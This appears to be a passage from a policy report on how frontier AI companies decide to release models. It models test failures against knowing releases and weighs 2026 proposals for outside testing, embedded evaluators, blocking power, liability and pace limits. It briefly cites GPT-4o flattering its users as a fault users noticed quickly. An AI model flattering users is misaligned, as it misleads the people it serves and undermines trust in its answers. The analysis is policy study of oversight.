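(1/2)ⁿ

The miscounted survey answer in February and the missing caveat in August both seem to have made the models look less capable. Two errors would both do this by chance a quarter of the time, so it is no evidence of a motive, whereas eight would all do it about once in 256 times. The comparison would have to include every statement that researchers could check, because reviewers who look for understatements will mostly find them.

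People with no stake in the answer also underestimated the acceleration, so the misjudgement could clearly be made honestly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But these outsiders did not have Anthropic's data, and the company's private estimate was already close to two times, so their mistake is weak evidence of why the caveat was missing.

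Anthropic's incentives don't settle the question either. A company may want to avoid crossing a threshold that brings new obligations or criticism, but one preparing to sell shares may also benefit from saying that its AI speeds up research. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

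Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This uncertainty makes an honest difference of judgement about the size of the speed-up more likely, but it doesn't explain why the public version sounded more certain than the private one.

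### A former employee's account of OpenAI's norms

Surveys of aircraft engineers suggest that group norms and managers' attitudes influence violations. No comparable survey of AI companies' release decisions is available, but some former employees have described their companies' norms. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's launch safety reports, resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic*. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and that OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care.

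Robinson mainly objects to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a model, looking for problems and improving the safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. If he is right, the company is accepting some failures in advance so that it can learn from them. Because the company permits this risk-taking, staff could take part in it without breaking any rules.

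OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. That could be true even if Robinson is right, because a company can improve its safeguards while the risks grow faster.

Robinson worked close to a dozen launches, so he is well placed to describe how people at OpenAI talked about risk and deadlines. But he is one person, and people who resign in protest are likely to think worse of a company than those who stay. A confidential survey asking current staff whether their colleagues would support them if they tried to delay a launch would be better evidence of the norms. To find out whether those norms affect decisions, researchers would also need to compare the answers with what teams did when a test result was ambiguous.

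## Which remedies would carry over to AI release decisions

An AI company can release a dangerous model because its tests missed the danger, or it can release the model despite knowing about the danger. Better tests should prevent the first kind of release, and better incentives should prevent the second.

### Missed dangers and ignored warnings

Let d be the chance that a new model is dangerous, s the chance that tests detect the danger, and v the chance that the company releases the model despite the warning. The chance of a dangerous release is then:

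P = d × [(1 − s) + s × v]

Inside the brackets, 1 − s covers the dangers the tests miss, and s × v covers those the company knows about and accepts. The table uses invented figures, with d at 10% throughout.

| | s | v | Chance of a dangerous release | Share of dangerous releases made knowingly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60% | 30% | 5.8% | 31% |
| Better tests | 90% | 30% | 3.7% | 73% |
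| Better incentives | 60% | 5% | 4.3% | 7% |
| Both | 90% | 5% | 1.45% | 31% |

At the starting point, raising s by one percentage point lowers the total in the brackets by 0.7 points (1 − v), and cutting v by one point lowers it by 0.6 (s). Once the tests have improved, the figures are 0.7 and 0.9, so incentives become the better investment if a point of each costs the same. Each remedy also makes the other more useful. For example, cutting v from 30% to 5% prevents 1.5 dangerous releases per 100 new models with the original tests and 2.25 with the better ones.

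Knowing releases include both violations and permitted risk-taking. A new rule would turn some permitted risk-taking into violations without necessarily making it less common.

The formula treats danger as yes-or-no, although real tests produce scores that may fall close to a threshold. It also uses the same v for every danger, though a company is presumably more willing to release a model that flatters users than one that could help someone make a weapon. Finally, it keeps d fixed when tests improve, but managers who trust their tests might start riskier projects, much as skid training seems to encourage some drivers to go faster.

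The formula also omits false alarms. If the tests flag 20% of safe models, then out of 100 new models they flag six dangerous ones and 18 safe ones, so three-quarters of the warnings are false. Managers who notice this may stop taking warnings seriously, as anaesthetists may with unreliable alarms. More accurate tests could therefore lower v as well as raise s.

### Commercial pressure and paid testers

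Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warns in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom", which would raise v in the formula. Better tests could also raise v, because each extra danger they detect is another launch the company has to delay or cancel. If v doubled to 60% as s rose to 90%, the chance of a dangerous release would be 6.4%, which is higher than before the tests improved. With s at 90%, this would be true for any v above about 53%.

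Tests can also get worse if the tester's pay depends on the result. In Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories they inspected reported at most 12% of those over the dust limit. If the people testing AI models reported dangers at that rate, the chance of a dangerous release would be 9.2%, barely better than with no tests. Better incentives for the company's managers would then achieve almost nothing, because the managers would rarely hear about dangers. Cutting v to 5% would lower the chance only to 8.9%.

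The formula counts those releases as missed dangers even though somebody hid the danger on purpose. Better incentives for the tester would therefore raise s. The same is true when a company avoids running a test because it might delay a launch. So the usual approach of reducing errors with information and violations with incentives doesn't map neatly onto s and v.

### Whether the older findings apply

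Remedies that worked on roads, in hospitals and in factories may have depended on conditions that don't hold at AI companies. Four conditions seem especially important: frequent feedback, stable rules written by someone else, compliance that outsiders can observe, and a large number of similar people or organisations.

AI companies mostly don't get frequent feedback on their releases. Hospital staff clean their hands many times a day, and the two hand hygiene campaigns with lasting results gave staff feedback on how they were doing. A company makes far fewer major releases, and a dangerous one might do no visible harm for months. If every release had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, a company would still have about a 12% chance of making 20 releases without a catastrophe, in which case its staff might conclude that their shortcuts were safe. The finding that goals and feedback reduce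 violations therefore applies less strongly to AI releases.

Feedback is faster for minor faults, as when users noticed GPT-4o's flattery within days. A company could also give its testers feedback without waiting for harm. For example, it could plant known dangers in some models and count how many the testers find. That count could also be used to estimate s.

The condition about rules is not met either, because AI companies can rewrite their own safety frameworks. Sara Jacobs, a Democratic congresswoman, complains in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "the companies write their own rules". The findings on speed cameras and workplace inspections are therefore weaker evidence about AI release decisions, since both enforce rules that the people breaking them could not change. A company that expects strict enforcement of its own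 framework might write a vaguer one.

A government could write the rules instead, but it would need to know what to measure and would have to keep changing the rules as models improved. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's 2026 proposal for federal regulation because it specifies how federal law would override state law in much more detail than how to measure danger or where to set thresholds.

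Outsiders can observe some kinds of compliance but not others. A second tester with access to the same model can repeat a test and compare the scores, much as engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. The Gujarat finding should therefore carry over fairly well to test scores, but less well to the final judgement about whether a model is safe enough. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compares outside verification of AI models to "an independent crash test", but safety engineers have a much better idea of what a car should survive than of what an AI model might do.

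Regulators could instead limit the risk itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of requiring companies to incur less than a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed at that limit would incur a risk of about 11% over the year. The group thinks such a rule could shape companies' incentives more precisely than other limits, but accepts that risk assessments are subjective. A manager who wanted to launch could argue for a lower risk estimate without falsifying anything.

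Finally, researchers would have very few companies to study. The top tier of one bill before Congress covers roughly five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill. Suppose researchers tried a remedy at two of the five, chosen at random, and both then did better than the other three. Chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, so even the best possible result would fall short of the usual standard of evidence.

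This weakens every finding that is an average over many organisations, including those on inspections and corporate deterrence. An average across thousands of inspected workplaces is a poor guide to how one company with an unusual founder will respond to an inspector. Researchers would learn more from randomising within a company, for instance by choosing at random which tests an outsider repeats.

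The average also matters less when one company can do most of the damage. Suppose that five companies each release a model, and four have improved both their tests and their incentives while the fifth has changed neither. The fifth company accounts for half of the expected dangerous releases, because its rate of 5.8% equals the sum of the other four (4 × 1.45%). Amodei makes a similar point in an essay quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), writing that "all it takes is the defection of one company". But a small number of companies is also easier to oversee, because a government could put evaluators in all five but could never put them in every factory.

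### The proposals and their status

In that essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines five elements of a possible law. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside testing and audits, and let evaluators work inside the company. The law would also prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement and limit how fast the whole industry advances.

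Members of Congress have proposed three major bills on advanced AI, and none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them as they stood on 4 December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and give the government power to block dangerous ones.

- The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models from inside the companies, against standards that the government sets. Jacobs, her fellow Democrat Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service, and it is the only one of the three with current support from both parties.
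- The MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before it releases an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced it on 3 December.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and relies on independent verification organisations, as MONITOR also does. The original bill has been with House committees since 23 July, as LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records. Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, has since revised it, but her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte, has not formally joined the new version.

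The present Congress ends in early January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse unless a member reintroduces it. Democrats will then control both houses. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any such law.

The White House and AI companies have agreed a 31 December deadline for hiring external safety auditors. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have also set January dates for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

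### What each proposal would change

| Proposal | What it mainly changes | Likely effect in the formula | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Information | Raises s, if the tester is independent | Amodei and all three bills |
| Evaluators inside companies | Information and incentives | Raises s and may lower v | Amodei and SAFE |
| Power to block a release | The company's freedom to choose | Lowers v for dangers the government knows about | Amodei and all three bills |
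| Liability for harm | Incentives | Lowers v and may raise s | SAFE |
| Whistleblower protection | Information and incentives | Lowers v and may raise s | The June 2026 draft that preceded FRONTIER |
| Limits on pace | Time pressure | May raise s and lower v | Amodei and SAFE |

**Outside testing.** The value of outside testing depends on who chooses and pays the tester. The July version of FRONTIER would require the largest developers to "retain" a verification organisation, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. If that means the developer picks and pays the verifier, the verifier would have much the same conflict of interest as the auditors in Gujarat. The market would have about five customers, so losing one could cost a verifier a large share of its revenue.

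The bill has some protection against this. The government would license the verifiers, the law would forbid them to misrepresent anything important, and Congress's auditors would report every year on their independence. Fathom, which supports the bill, welcomes competition between verifiers and the government's power to revoke a licence. But Gujarat's regulator also recertified its auditors every two years, and false reports were still common. Competition could make matters worse if developers prefer lenient verifiers. A law could instead copy the parts of the Gujarat reform that FRONTIER leaves out, by assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a common fund and having someone repeat a sample of their tests.

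SAFE would avoid the problem by using government evaluators. They would need to be skilled enough to find dangers that the company's own staff had missed, and AI companies pay such people very well. The June draft would have let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, pay technical experts more than the normal federal scale, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

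Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies to have "roughly employee-like access", and says Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator who can read internal messages may learn about a worrying result that never reaches an official report, and staff who know this have less reason to hide such results. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff called independent monitors inside these companies one of the most promising suggestions.

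Cockpit observers can promise pilots that nobody will use the observations to punish them, but evaluators who report to a regulator can't promise this to a company's staff, who may then move awkward conversations elsewhere. A company could have one group of evaluators for enforcement and another for confidential research into how its decisions go wrong.

**Power to block.** Like a speed limiter that the driver can't override, blocking works whatever the company's motives. But the government can only block a model it knows is dangerous. If it learned of 80% of the dangers that tests detected and blocked all of those models, v would fall from 30% to 6%. Blocking would have no effect on dangers that the tests missed.

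Under the July version of FRONTIER, a verifier who decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. A company that defied the Secretary's order could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, compared with up to $1 million for most other breaches. If an early launch were worth $5 million a day, the smaller fine would not deter a company that cared only about money, even if the fine were certain. The larger fine would deter it if the chance of a penalty were above 50%. Wilfully violating an order would also be a crime, so prosecutors would have to distinguish wilful violations from errors.

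New rules can also lead to workarounds, as bar-code scanners did in hospitals. Under the July bill, developers would have to publish a report on any new or "substantially modified" model. A company in a hurry would have a reason to call its next model a minor update, so the requirement's effect depends heavily on how the regulator defines a substantial modification.

**Liability.** SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. A company that is liable whether or not it knew of a danger has a reason to look for dangers before release. If it were liable only for dangers it knew about, it might do better not to look, like the maintenance manager with the suspect bolts. In either case, a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability should deter moderate accidents better than catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block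 unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have considered a broader legal duty of care for AI companies.

**Whistleblower protection.** Employees can report only what somebody already knows, so whistleblower protection mainly remedies knowing releases and results that testers have hidden. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the June draft had a section on it. The summary of the July bill lists none. In aviation, fear of blame or prosecution seems to discourage reporting, so reducing that fear should make people report more. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, and nobody has shown the effect at AI companies.

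**Limits on pace.** Time pressure was associated with both lapses and shortcuts among aircraft engineers, so a slower pace might improve AI companies' tests and make managers less tempted to ignore them. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a company could not use a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic already waits 14 days after training each model and has postponed training its next one from November to January to work on security and alignment. SAFE would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

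A limit on pace might not relieve the pressure, though. Companies could use the extra weeks to add features, or a company that slowed down alone could fall behind and feel more hurried. The limit would probably have to bind every leading company to work.

None of these proposals directly tries to change the norms inside companies, although setting goals and working with role models produced some of the best results in hospitals. Amodei describes an informal method in which he asks job candidates who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, and a rival could adopt a practice to attract recruits without taking it seriously when a launch is at stake.

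### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that Amodei should have much influence over the rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow down and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit on pace could help the leading company keep its lead. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic, though Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to his September essay. Amodei's motives don't show that the proposals would fail, but they are a good reason to have people outside the industry set the thresholds and waiting periods. He agrees with Karpf that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

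Industry critics object to the cost and intrusion of outside checks. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about an "aggressive auditing regime" and requirements to share data. The complaint is partly justified, since evaluators with wide access to a company's secrets are a security risk. But an audit limited to what the company chooses to show would do little to raise s.

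Others worry more about the government than about the companies. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the president already controls releases without permission from Congress. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model but fears that a president could secretly favour friendly companies and punish critics.

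This is a strong objection to blocking models in secret. If approval depended on a company's politics, blocking would do little to stop dangerous releases, and companies would have another reason to hide bad results. The objection is weaker against a blocking power with legal limits. Under the July version of FRONTIER, the Secretary would have to justify each order in writing, orders would expire after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary renewed them based on a new finding, and the company could challenge them in court.

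Hashim and colleagues think SAFE is the strongest of the three bills but consider its timetable its biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the government could block a dangerous model but would depend largely on the company's own tests to learn that it was dangerous. With the invented figures, cutting v to 5% while s stayed at 60% would lower the chance of a dangerous release from 5.8% to 4.3%, and 93% of the remaining dangerous releases would involve dangers the tests had missed.
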